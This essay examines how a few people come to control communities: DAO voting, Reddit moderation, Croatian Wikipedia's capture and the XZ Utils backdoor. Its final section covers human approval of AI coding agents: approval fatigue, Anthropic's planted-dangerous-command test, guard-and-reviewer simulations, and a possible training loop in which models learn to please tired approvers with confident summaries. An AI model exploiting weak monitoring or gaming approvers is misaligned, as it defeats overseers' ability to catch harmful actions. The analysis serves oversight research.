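In a study published in April 2026, Pahari and colleagues used ownership data from September 2025 to examine 48 Ethereum DAOs chosen from those with the largest treasuries. In 39 of them (81.3%), ten holders had more than half of the voting power.

This figure describes the votes people could cast, so abstention does not affect it, whereas Tchuente's figure for the top three voters counts votes cast and so reflects both unequal ownership and abstention.

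Suppose the ten largest holders always vote, and together own a share *s* of the tokens. If a share *p* of the remaining tokens also vote, the ten cast

s/(s + p(1 − s))

of all votes. This is the same formula as for reviewers who always accept an invitation.

| Share of tokens owned by the top ten | Their share of votes if everyone else votes | If 20% of other tokens vote | If 5% of other tokens vote |
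|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 36% | 69% |
| 30% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 97% |

In the top row, the ten control the outcome only because so many others don't vote. In the bottom row, they would have a majority even if everybody voted. The burden of oversight could explain the concentration of power in the top row, but in the bottom row power was already concentrated before the first proposal. A study that measures only votes cast can't distinguish between these DAOs.

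Registration also makes turnout figures hard to compare. In the 36 DAOs that require it, holders had registered an average of 21% of outstanding tokens (those neither in the DAO's treasury nor locked up for employees and investors). Only four had more than half registered. This may help explain why *Democracy for DAOs* found much higher participation, averaging 64%, than *Concave is the New Linear*. If the 64% referred to registered tokens, it would equal about 13% of outstanding tokens in a DAO with the average registration rate.

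Many of the unregistered tokens belong to people who can't easily vote. On average, centralised exchanges hold more than 10% of outstanding tokens for their customers. Another 3.5% are in automated trading and lending services, many of which have no way to register them. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and these services together hold more tokens than are registered to vote.

The exchanges could vote on their customers' behalf, but that would concentrate power further. In 2022 the exchange Binance registered its customers' tokens to vote in Uniswap. After a public outcry, it withdrew and called the registration a mistake. Customers who keep their tokens at Binance may not be tired of voting, so reducing the number of proposals wouldn't bring their votes back.

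### Lending a vote to somebody else

Most of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined let token holders delegate, which means assigning their votes to someone else while keeping the tokens. Holders can take the votes back at any time. Delegation increases how much voting power is used, but it also concentrates that power.

For example, suppose 1,000 people own one token each and 50 of them vote. Turnout is 5%, and any three voters cast 6% of the votes. If 300 of the others then delegate to three of the voters, 100 to each, those three cast 303 of 350 votes. Turnout has risen to 35% and their share to 87%. An organisation that reported only turnout would seem to have become much more democratic.

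The effect of delegation varies among real DAOs. Pahari and colleagues compared how much power the top ten voters have with and without delegation. Delegation raised their share by more than five percentage points in about a fifth of the DAOs, and by 19.5 points in Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. It made almost no difference in about 40% of the DAOs that allow it, apparently because few people used it. Delegation made power less concentrated in one exception, 0x, where a holder can split votes among several delegates.

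Staking has created a similar arrangement by accident. Curve, a DAO that runs an exchange, tries to reward commitment by giving the most votes and the largest share of profits to people who lock up their tokens for four years. Many holders want the profits but not the wait, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them up, gets the votes and gives the holders a substitute token they can sell. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the voting power in Curve and 46% in Frax, another DAO.

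### Can a few delegates decide better?

Low turnout is less worrying if the people who vote understand what they are voting on. A holder with a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens has little reason to spend an evening reading code, but a delegate who votes for thousands of holders can read it once for all of them.

Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, helps show when delegation works. Suppose a question has a right answer and everyone votes independently. If each of 101 voters has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 58% of the time. If three delegates each have an 80% chance, their majority is right about 90% of the time.

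A large enough crowd can still usually be right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But this requires their errors to be independent. If most of them follow the same post on social media, their votes contain little more information than the post. And if the post lowers each voter's chance of being right to 49%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

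The argument for delegates is therefore strong for questions such as whether a piece of code has a security hole, as long as the crowd is small or badly informed. It is much weaker for questions about who should get treasury money, because these have no neutral right answer, and a delegate may know exactly what a proposal does and support it because it benefits them.

Delegators can dismiss such a delegate only if they notice, so somebody still has to watch how the delegates vote. Delegation therefore replaces a large oversight duty with a smaller one. Inattentive holders may still be able to help in an emergency. Low turnout nearly allowed a malicious proposal to take money from the treasury of the DAO Indexed Finance, but a prominent member raised the alarm and many people voted against the proposal at the last minute.

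### Compound's Proposal 289

A group called the Golden Boys tested this kind of reserve in July 2024. The group, led by a large token holder known only by the pseudonym Humpy, proposed moving 499,000 COMP, then worth about $24 million, from Compound's treasury into goldCOMP, an investment product the group had created. Earlier versions of the plan had failed.

Supporters argued that the tokens would earn a return instead of sitting idle. Opponents called the proposal a governance attack. They feared it would hand the DAO's money to one faction, which might also gain votes. The fear about votes was reasonable, because 499,000 votes would have been enough to meet Compound's quorum on their own.

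Voting ended on Sunday 28 July. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, or 51.8% to 48.2%. The votes cast equaled about 13% of all COMP tokens, and the margin equaled about 0.5% of all tokens.

Most of the other 87% probably went unused because holders had not registered those tokens before the proposal was made. Pahari and colleagues found that holders had registered only 19.2% of COMP by September 2025. If the figure was similar in July 2024, holders voted with about two-thirds of the registered tokens, which is a high turnout. Even so, roughly 600,000 registered tokens would have gone unused, about 12 times the margin, so a modest effort to get their holders to vote could have changed the result.

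The two sides negotiated a settlement within days, before the treasury's 499,000 tokens had moved. Humpy agreed to cancel the proposal in return for a plan to pay part of Compound's reserves to people who staked COMP. Humpy stood to gain from the new plan as a large holder, but so did anyone else willing to stake, including people who hadn't voted.

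## How doing most of the review work turns into control

The two sides at Compound needed tokens to win a vote, and anyone could buy them. People on a discussion forum or an encyclopedia instead gain influence mostly by doing the work, and a few of them usually do most of it.

### How unevenly moderators share the work

Li and colleagues calculated a Gini index of moderation work for each of the 36 subreddits in their sample that had at least ten human moderators. The values ranged from 0.47 to 0.90, with a median of 0.74. In a team of ten, an index of 0.74 could mean that two people each do 47% of the work and the other eight share the remaining 6%. On one news forum, the most active moderator did 72% of the moderation.

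*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, by the same researchers, uses the logs to estimate how much time each moderator spent. The busiest 10% accounted for 68% of the time and the busiest 20% for 82%, while the median moderator spent ten seconds a day. These figures combine busy and quiet forums, so part of the inequality comes from differences in how much work each forum had. Even the busiest 10% averaged less than eight minutes of logged work a day.

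None of this shows that the busiest moderators abuse their position. The logs also count every action equally, so changing a rule counts the same as removing one advert, although the new rule may determine thousands of later removals. On an average day, human moderators across the whole sample removed about 1,500 comments and edited forum rules three times.

The logs also don't record some of the work, such as arguing about policy with other moderators, so a moderator who mostly does that would look inactive. Li and colleagues mention earlier interviews that distinguished the "head mod" from the "janitor", and the person who did 72% of the work could be either.

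To detect abuse, researchers would have to look at the decisions themselves. For example, they could check whether a moderator removes criticism of the moderators more often than similar criticism of other people, or how often colleagues reverse that moderator's decisions.

### How work becomes control

A reviewer with a long queue has to choose what to look at. If nobody reviews a pull request, it fails without a decision, and its author has nothing to appeal. Lamb published his priorities, and most contributors would probably accept his reasons. But a maintainer with a grudge could use the same freedom to let a rival's work sit for months.

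Whoever decides most of the cases also sets most of the precedents. Suppose a forum has no rule about job adverts, but its busiest moderator always removes them. The other moderators do the same to be consistent, members stop posting adverts, and eventually somebody writes the ban into the rules, although nobody ever discussed it.

Choosing newcomers can have a larger effect over time. Suppose four members of a team of nine are allies, and they control appointments. Two of the nine leave each year, at random, and the allies replace them with friends. After one year, the allies have a majority five times out of six. After four years, fewer than two of the other five members remain on average, even though the allies haven't pushed anyone out. Administrators have a milder form of this power on the Wikipedia editions where a candidate for administrator needs one of them as a sponsor.

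Access rights let people take actions such as banning a user, publishing a new version of a program or appointing a colleague without persuading anybody. One person can hold such rights in many communities, although Reddit now limits how many large forums a person may moderate. Volunteers usually earn these rights through good work, but they often keep them even if they stop working or their motives change.

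Someone who does most of the work is also hard to replace. If the busiest moderator left that news forum, the others would have to do more than three and a half times as much work to keep up, so they have a reason to give way in a dispute even if that moderator never threatens to leave. This kind of power ends when the person stops working or somebody else learns the job, while control over appointments can continue in either case.

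### Testing the "iron law of oligarchy"

Robert Michels, a German sociologist, studied political parties in the early twentieth century and proposed an "iron law of oligarchy". He argued that as a membership organisation grows, a small group of early leaders monopolises power and then uses it to pursue interests that differ from the members'.

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, tested this on wikis hosted by Wikia, whose wikis also followed Wikipedia's pattern of rise and decline. A Wikia wiki can have any number of administrators, and adding one costs nothing, so if a growing wiki doesn't add any, the software is not the reason.

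Shaw and Hill started with 76,473 wikis and selected the 1% with the most contributors. After they removed some with faulty data, 683 remained. The median wiki had 218 contributors and seven administrators. The researchers divided each wiki's history into weeks and tested three predictions, adjusting for the wiki's age, its number of administrators and how active it was that week.

| Prediction for a growing wiki | What Shaw and Hill measured | Estimated change if the number of contributors doubles |
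|---|---|---|
| Leaders share formal power less | Odds of adding an administrator in a given week | 14% lower |
| Leaders do more of the governing | Administrators' edits to pages about running the wiki | 2% higher |
| Leaders and members want different things | Administrators' reversals of edits by experienced contributors | 3% higher |

For the third prediction, Shaw and Hill counted contributors as experienced if at least five of their edits had survived and other editors had undone no more than a quarter of their work. This excludes most vandalism, so a reversal is more likely to reflect a real disagreement.

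All three results are statistically significant and in the direction Michels predicted, but the second and third are tiny. The study's text greatly overstates them, giving 3% more administrator edits and 5% more reversals for every 1% more contributors. The coefficients in its table are 0.025 and 0.045, which mean increases of 0.025% and 0.045%. The figures in the text can't be right, because at that rate doubling the number of contributors would multiply reversals by about 32. Elsewhere, Shaw and Hill acknowledge that for a typical wiki the effects amount to fractions of an edit per week, and that members might not experience one more reversal every few weeks as a shift into oligarchy.

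The result for new administrators is more substantial. Administrators were a fairly closed group, and they became more closed as wikis grew. For example, Seattle Wiki, a guide to the city, added no administrators between late 2005 and 2010, while its number of contributors kept rising. The same few people stayed in charge, but they reversed experienced contributors' edits less often as time passed.

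The study measures a wiki's size by counting everyone who has ever contributed from a registered account, so the number doesn't fall when people leave. The statistical model also controls for how many people were active each week. If two wikis each have 20 active contributors, the "larger" one is the one with more past contributors. The results may therefore partly reflect turnover, and they can't show what happens to power when a wiki's group of contributors shrinks.

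A reversal also doesn't show who was right. Shaw and Hill accept that a small elite may not be a problem if it represents the members, and they found some wikis more democratic than others. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) describes it as still unclear whether open-source projects develop conventional power structures, so it is uncertain whether the pattern extends to programming.

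So these wikis provide good evidence that early leaders keep their positions, which fits the fourth link of the proposed chain. They provide much weaker evidence for the fifth, that leaders use those positions against the members.

### How a small group took over Croatian Wikipedia

From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. One example is its article on Jasenovac, where Croatia's fascist regime ran a concentration and extermination camp during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020, the article described Jasenovac as a collection and labour camp and gave Holocaust deniers' death tolls as much weight as historians' estimates.

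*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) compares Croatian Wikipedia with the Serbian edition. The two started in the same month and had about the same number of readers, and nationalist ideas appealed to people on both, but nobody captured the Serbian edition.

In 2022, the researchers interviewed 15 people, including five who worked mainly on Croatian Wikipedia, four who worked mainly on Serbian Wikipedia and five who worked across many editions. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers label passages in the transcripts, group the labels into themes and build an explanation from the themes. The explanation is a hypothesis that other researchers then have to test on new cases.

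Kharazian and colleagues concluded that three conditions together made the takeover possible:

1. Croatian Wikipedia was worth capturing, because it had a large audience and editors who cared about national history.
2. In its early years, it did little to bring new people into positions of authority.
3. It relied on personal relationships instead of formal rules.

The first condition also applied to Serbian Wikipedia, but the other two did not.

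| | Croatian Wikipedia | Serbian Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Early route to becoming an administrator | Personal ties to the core group | Staying active for a month |
| Procedure for removing administrators | None on the policy page in June 2021 | A vote, with written rules |
| Safeguards in elections | The core group often rigged votes with fake accounts | Voters needed an account at least three months old and enough recent edits |
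| Policy on blocking users | Still only a proposal in October 2022 | Extensive |
| Active editors per month since 2016 | 181 | 318 |

The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia began when its founders became much less involved, between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, one of the new administrators was practically the only active "bureaucrat", a user who can appoint administrators.

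A second leader set up private channels on Discord and Telegram, where the group agreed on its positions before presenting them to everyone else. According to one interviewee, this leader also installed friends as administrators and as "checkusers", who can see technical data that helps reveal when one person uses several accounts. Checkusers are normally a project's first defence against coordinated abuse, so the group now controlled the people responsible for detecting it. The interviewee said that one of these checkusers later fabricated data to protect himself.

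In this case, appointments and access rights mattered more than how much work anyone did. Nothing in the interviews suggests that the group took over because its members did most of the editing, or that overwork drove its opponents away.

### When control causes attrition

In the proposed chain, attrition leads to control, but on Croatian Wikipedia control also drove editors away. The administrators blocked critics and undid their edits. One interviewee recalled an administrator citing a rule against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the site's far-right bias. Administrators repeatedly deleted another interviewee's edits about LGBT topics, citing faults in language or style. Several interviewees said that a sizeable share of editors stopped contributing because the site had become so hostile.

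Having fewer opponents then made the group's position safer, because fewer people could notice what it was doing or vote against it. A researcher who saw only the resulting short list of active editors and the dominant group could not tell which had come first. Cause and effect are similarly hard to separate in Tchuente's DAOs, since a few powerful voters might discourage everyone else from voting.

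The number of editors gives only a rough idea of how many people the group drove out. Croatian has about 4.9 million native speakers and Serbian about 7.3 million. If Croatian Wikipedia had attracted editors at the Serbian rate, it would have had about 213 active editors a month instead of 181. The smaller population therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the two editions. The monthly average also covers some years after the takeover ended, and a headcount doesn't show whether the people who left had different views from those who stayed.

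Recruitment alone would not have solved the problem, because the same administrators could block any newcomer they disliked. By 2020, many of them had lost their positions, largely because of volunteer editors' efforts, and the worst offenders could no longer edit Wikipedia. Their successors began to write the missing rules. One newer administrator said protecting the site from vandalism still left too little time for that work, so the loss of editors continued to affect the site after the takeover ended.

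Kharazian and colleagues compared only two editions, so they can't separate the effects of openness and formal rules, because Serbian Wikipedia had both and Croatian Wikipedia had neither. They predict from their model that an edition with only one of them would face a medium risk. Serbian Wikipedia also had more editors and a local organisation that brought it outside attention.

The interviews have gaps too. Two former administrators with key roles in the takeover did not reply to the researchers. The researchers conducted nearly all the interviews in English because none of them speaks Croatian or Serbian fluently. The description of Serbian Wikipedia's generous early policy comes from one of its founders, who may remember it favourably. However, other interviewees also described the edition as open.

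### How an attacker gained control of XZ Utils

Serbian Wikipedia seems to have protected itself by giving newcomers authority quickly, but a maintainer at XZ Utils gave authority to a helpful newcomer who turned out to be an attacker.

XZ Utils is a set of open-source tools for compressing files, and many Linux systems depend on it. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and in 2022 he was still maintaining the software as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack on the project from emails and project records.

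In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. In April 2022, someone calling himself Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was taking too long to accept one of them, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May, a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained a related version of the software. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

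The pressure increased in June. Kumar wrote that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that nobody was paying him. Ens expressed sympathy, then suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June, less than ten weeks after Kumar's first complaint, Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

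Kumar and Ens were probably invented. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Collin's backlog was real, but the complaints about it seem to have come from fake accounts used to get him to accept one particular person's help.

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 first published a release. Almost a year of apparently normal maintenance followed. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that could let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in.

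Andres Freund, who was not responsible for reviewing XZ Utils, discovered the backdoor in it. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) describes how he noticed that logins on some test systems were using too much processing power. He traced the problem to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first malicious release. By then the backdoor had reached development versions of several Linux systems.

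Collin (2024), in *xz backdoor*, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both malicious releases. He also writes that Jia Tan never had access to the project's main website, which Collin kept under his own control. After the attack, while the project's usual host had it suspended, he moved it back to that website. Keeping control of the website did not prevent the attack, but it made recovery easier.

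### What the attack shows about overload

The XZ Utils case fits the start of the proposed chain better than the end. Collin had too much to do, which gave the attacker an opening. But he had run the project for well over a decade without abusing his position. The abuse came from a newcomer with a hidden interest who had behaved for two years like a motivated reviewer.

A shortage of volunteers makes such an attack easier, even if the maintainer is as careful as ever. If ten honest people and one impostor offer to help, a maintainer who picks one at random has a 9% chance of choosing the impostor. If only one honest person and the impostor offer, the chance is 50%. The odds may be worse in practice, because an impostor can spend more time making a good impression than an honest volunteer with a job.

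Private communication probably also helped. Collin had mentioned that Jia Tan was helping him a lot "off-list", meaning outside the project's public mailing list. helsleym (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, pointed out that such help would be harder for others to check. On Croatian Wikipedia, private channels also hid how a few people reached their decisions. In both cases, private conversations would have looked normal at the time because collaborators often talk privately.

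The attack might also make overload worse. In the email thread after Freund's warning, one developer suggested that overloaded maintainers would now find it even harder to accept significant help. Engelhardt (2024) doubted that it would make much difference, and noted that the attacker had won the maintainers over with contributions. Neither developer offered data. If the first developer is right, some maintainers will turn away honest helpers, and their projects will recruit too few people because of an attack on another project.

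Such an attack can leave one person with more to do, as Collin's plans show. Nine days before Freund's public warning, Collin proposed listing himself and Jia Tan as maintainers of the compression code in the Linux kernel. In a later proposal for the version of XZ built for use inside Linux, he listed only himself.

Sharing authority worked better for Serbian Wikipedia than for XZ Utils, partly because the risks were easier to contain. Many people could see what a new Wikipedia administrator did, and another administrator could reverse a bad decision. A malicious software release can spread to other people's computers before anyone examines it, and XZ Utils had only one other maintainer who might have noticed one.

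### Why most small cores do no harm

Doing most of the work does not reliably lead to capture. The median index for the larger moderation teams in Li and colleagues' sample was 0.74, so highly unequal teams are normal on Reddit. Among Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions, Croatian remains the best-known case of capture, although people have reported similar problems on several others, including the Azerbaijani and Chinese editions. The XZ Utils attack was apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software, according to a timeline of the attack. These counts include only cases that somebody noticed, but small cores are so common that the share known to have gone wrong must be low.

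Small cores also have advantages. Their members know the project well, don't need long meetings and feel responsible for the result. After the XZ Utils attack, Antonio (2024), who maintains another compression program, lzip, described a helper who had worked with him for years, knew his code well and had reused some of it in her own programs. He argued that lzip was therefore unlikely to run short of maintainers. He had a reason to sound confident, because he was encouraging people to switch to lzip, but a helper who has worked with the maintainer for years and uses the code herself is a much safer successor than a stranger.

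Kharazian and colleagues cite a distinction from research on governments that helps separate harmful core groups from harmless ones. In ordinary corruption, people get officials to apply existing rules in their favour, while in capture they shape the basic rules themselves. By this standard, a moderator who lets a friend's advert through is corrupt, but captures the forum only by gaining control of who can become a moderator, what counts as an offence and who hears appeals.

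Three questions help tell whether a core has this kind of control:

- Can people outside the core see how it makes decisions?
- Can someone else reverse those decisions or remove the people who made them?
- Can a person who disagrees with the core still join it?

For most of the decade in which Croatian Wikipedia was captured, the answers to these questions were mostly no. Serbian Wikipedia had a voting procedure for removing administrators, and one interviewee described its editors as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers. Another believed this mix helped people step in before disputes escalated.

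A core without formal protections may still be harmless. Collin controlled XZ Utils for years with little to stop him from misusing it, and he served its users well. But the users of such a project depend on the character of one or two people and on whom those people choose to trust. Mature projects depend less on individuals. One interviewee who worked across many Wikipedias said that private cliques exist on all sorts of editions but pose little risk on well-established ones such as English, where existing power structures are hard to subvert.

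People who can't change a captured project can sometimes leave and work elsewhere. Open-source licences let anyone copy a program and develop it separately, and Wikipedia's text is also free to reuse. Some editors tired of the nationalist disputes moved to Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia, a fourth edition in the same group of languages, which interviewees described as a refuge and the least contentious of the four. But it had only about 40 active editors a month and half as many readers as the Croatian edition. Most readers stayed with the site that the group controlled. Search engines favoured the national editions, and one interviewee said that most Croatian internet users didn't know the refuge existed.

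## When people must approve the work of AI agents

Unlike editors who had had enough of Croatian Wikipedia, an employee who has to approve an AI agent's work usually can't leave without giving up the job. But the employee can stop reading and approve everything, so people in this role may disengage long before they leave.

In an AI agent, a language model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Most of the research concerns agents that write software. A programmer might ask one to fix a bug, and it would read files, run tests and change some code. Before some of these actions, it stops and prompts the programmer to approve or reject the action. This can happen hundreds of times a day. When the agent has finished, somebody reviews the code, often as a pull request. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls a person with this duty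 an "approver", one of five roles that range from operator to observer.

### Reading the code but not the commands

Reviewing an agent's code doesn't replace checking its actions. A command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about both duties. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts. The sample was not representative, and Wu and colleagues discarded 251 of the original 583 responses because people had finished the survey too quickly.

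*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 40.2% of the software practitioners surveyed let agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Another worried about permissions at first but relaxed as the agent kept asking for similar ones.

If an agent asks for 200 approvals a day, reading each request for 20 seconds takes more than an hour, while clicking "approve" after two seconds takes less than seven minutes in total. The log records an approval either way. A volunteer maintainer can let a queue grow, but this agent stops until somebody answers, and approving is the quickest way to restart it.

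The person who approves an agent's actions often has a stake in the result, because the programmer who checks them is also the one who wants the task finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that people who benefit from an agent's output not be the ones who approve it.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

People who approve one request after another may stop paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users often disagree with Claude Code's plans, rejecting 39% of them.

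A better test is to plant a command that everyone should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would produce this drop, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because even fresh testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands. If real users behave the same way, rest breaks would at best return them to refusing about one in six.

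The testers would also have added little as a second check. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and testers refused only six of those. Using both would have caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89% for auto mode alone.

The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it made auto mode the default on several plans a week after publishing these figures. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming things and that auto mode is the better solution (Willison, 2026). But he notes that auto mode would still have missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

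Data from real use are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

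### A model of a reviewer who tires

If every prompt uses up some attention, asking about everything could let more dangerous actions through than asking less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this idea with a simulation. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score, then either lets it run or "escalates" it to a human reviewer. The reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action is

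r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 60% at the 45th action and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan labelled 125 agent actions by hand, scored them with a guard that combined fixed rules and a language model, and varied how many the guard escalated.

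| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard escalates too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through by mistake. If it escalates too many, the reviewer is already tired when many of the dangerous ones arrive.

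No people took part in the simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. The best shares in the table are also a poor guide for real companies, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases. Of the 125 actions, 83 (66%) needed approval or blocking, which is close to the best share of 64%. Most of an ordinary agent's actions are harmless, so its best share would probably be much lower.

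Anthropic's experiment suggests a curve that starts at about 17% instead of 100% and falls to about 5%. That is still a large proportional drop, so asking less often might help. But a reviewer who starts at 17% can't make up for a bad guard, no matter how few actions the guard escalates.

People may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one focused on compliance. The model labeled 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer and only 45 as the cautious one. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers. Still, when someone approves an action that a colleague would have refused, fatigue isn't necessarily the reason.

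### What months of approving might do to reviewers

Turan's reviewer only gets tired, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents also damages the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiments.

People who must approve an AI agent's work have to pursue their own goal while judging a long, rapid series of steps, and they lose track of what the agent is doing and why. They tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Over time, they do less of the work themselves and lose the skill needed to spot mistakes. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem an irony of automation, because a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared for its rare failures.

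The evidence is stronger for some of these mechanisms than for others. Decades of research have documented automation bias. For shortcuts, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence on skill is less direct. Shen and Tamkin found in randomised experiments that developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well, but failing to learn something is different from losing a skill built over years of practice.

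The last mechanism is a feedback loop through training. If an AI company treats users' approvals as a sign of success, tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and later models may produce more of them. This resembles the peer review model in which poor reviewing attracts more weak manuscripts. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem but don't measure it in any real system.

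Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses.

### Do experienced users keep watching?

Some usage data suggest that people adapt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

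Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also describes oversight as a changing set of practices that begins while developers are configuring the agent and planning the work. If this is right, someone who ignores the prompts may still be supervising.

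However, interruptions would probably rise even if people paid no more attention than before, because someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing and has little need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and the next was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Many interruptions therefore have more to do with finishing the task than with preventing harm. The data also don't show that the same people approve automatically and interrupt more, only that both habits are more common among experienced users. People who found the agent frustrating may have quit long before their 750th session.

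The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often than less experienced ones, since they still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they may have had less to correct.

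### When output grows faster than reviewers

Even attentive reviewers have a limited number of hours. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that need review, L is the time each one takes and C is the reviewers' total time. If the load V × L grows by a fraction g each year and C stays the same, reviewers run out of time after

t = ln(s)/ln(1 + g)

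years, where s is the starting capacity divided by the starting load. With 30% growth, a team with twice the capacity it needs runs out after 2.6 years, and doubling the team would buy only another 2.6. Halving the growth rate to 15% would extend the original 2.6 years to five. Naito shows that steady hiring also only delays the problem if it adds the same number of reviewers each year. To keep up, the team would have to grow by the same percentage as the load.

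Naito's argument is mathematical and is not fitted to data from any institution. It concerns places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and journals. Applying it to a company is an inference, because a company can limit how much its own agents produce. But a company that has told its staff to produce more is unlikely to do so.

### A company that ordered twice the output

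In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) analysed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of colleagues whose use of AI had not changed.

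The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues' main estimate is that using the tools multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, mostly as developers gained experience. They can't determine the exact size of the effect because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

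The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than tripled.

The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The table combines the published percentages with the growth in volume to give approximate counts for every 100 pull requests at the start.

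| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests in total than before. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, since reviewers don't need to comment on good code. Reviewers leaving can't explain the change, because the number of reviewers grew.

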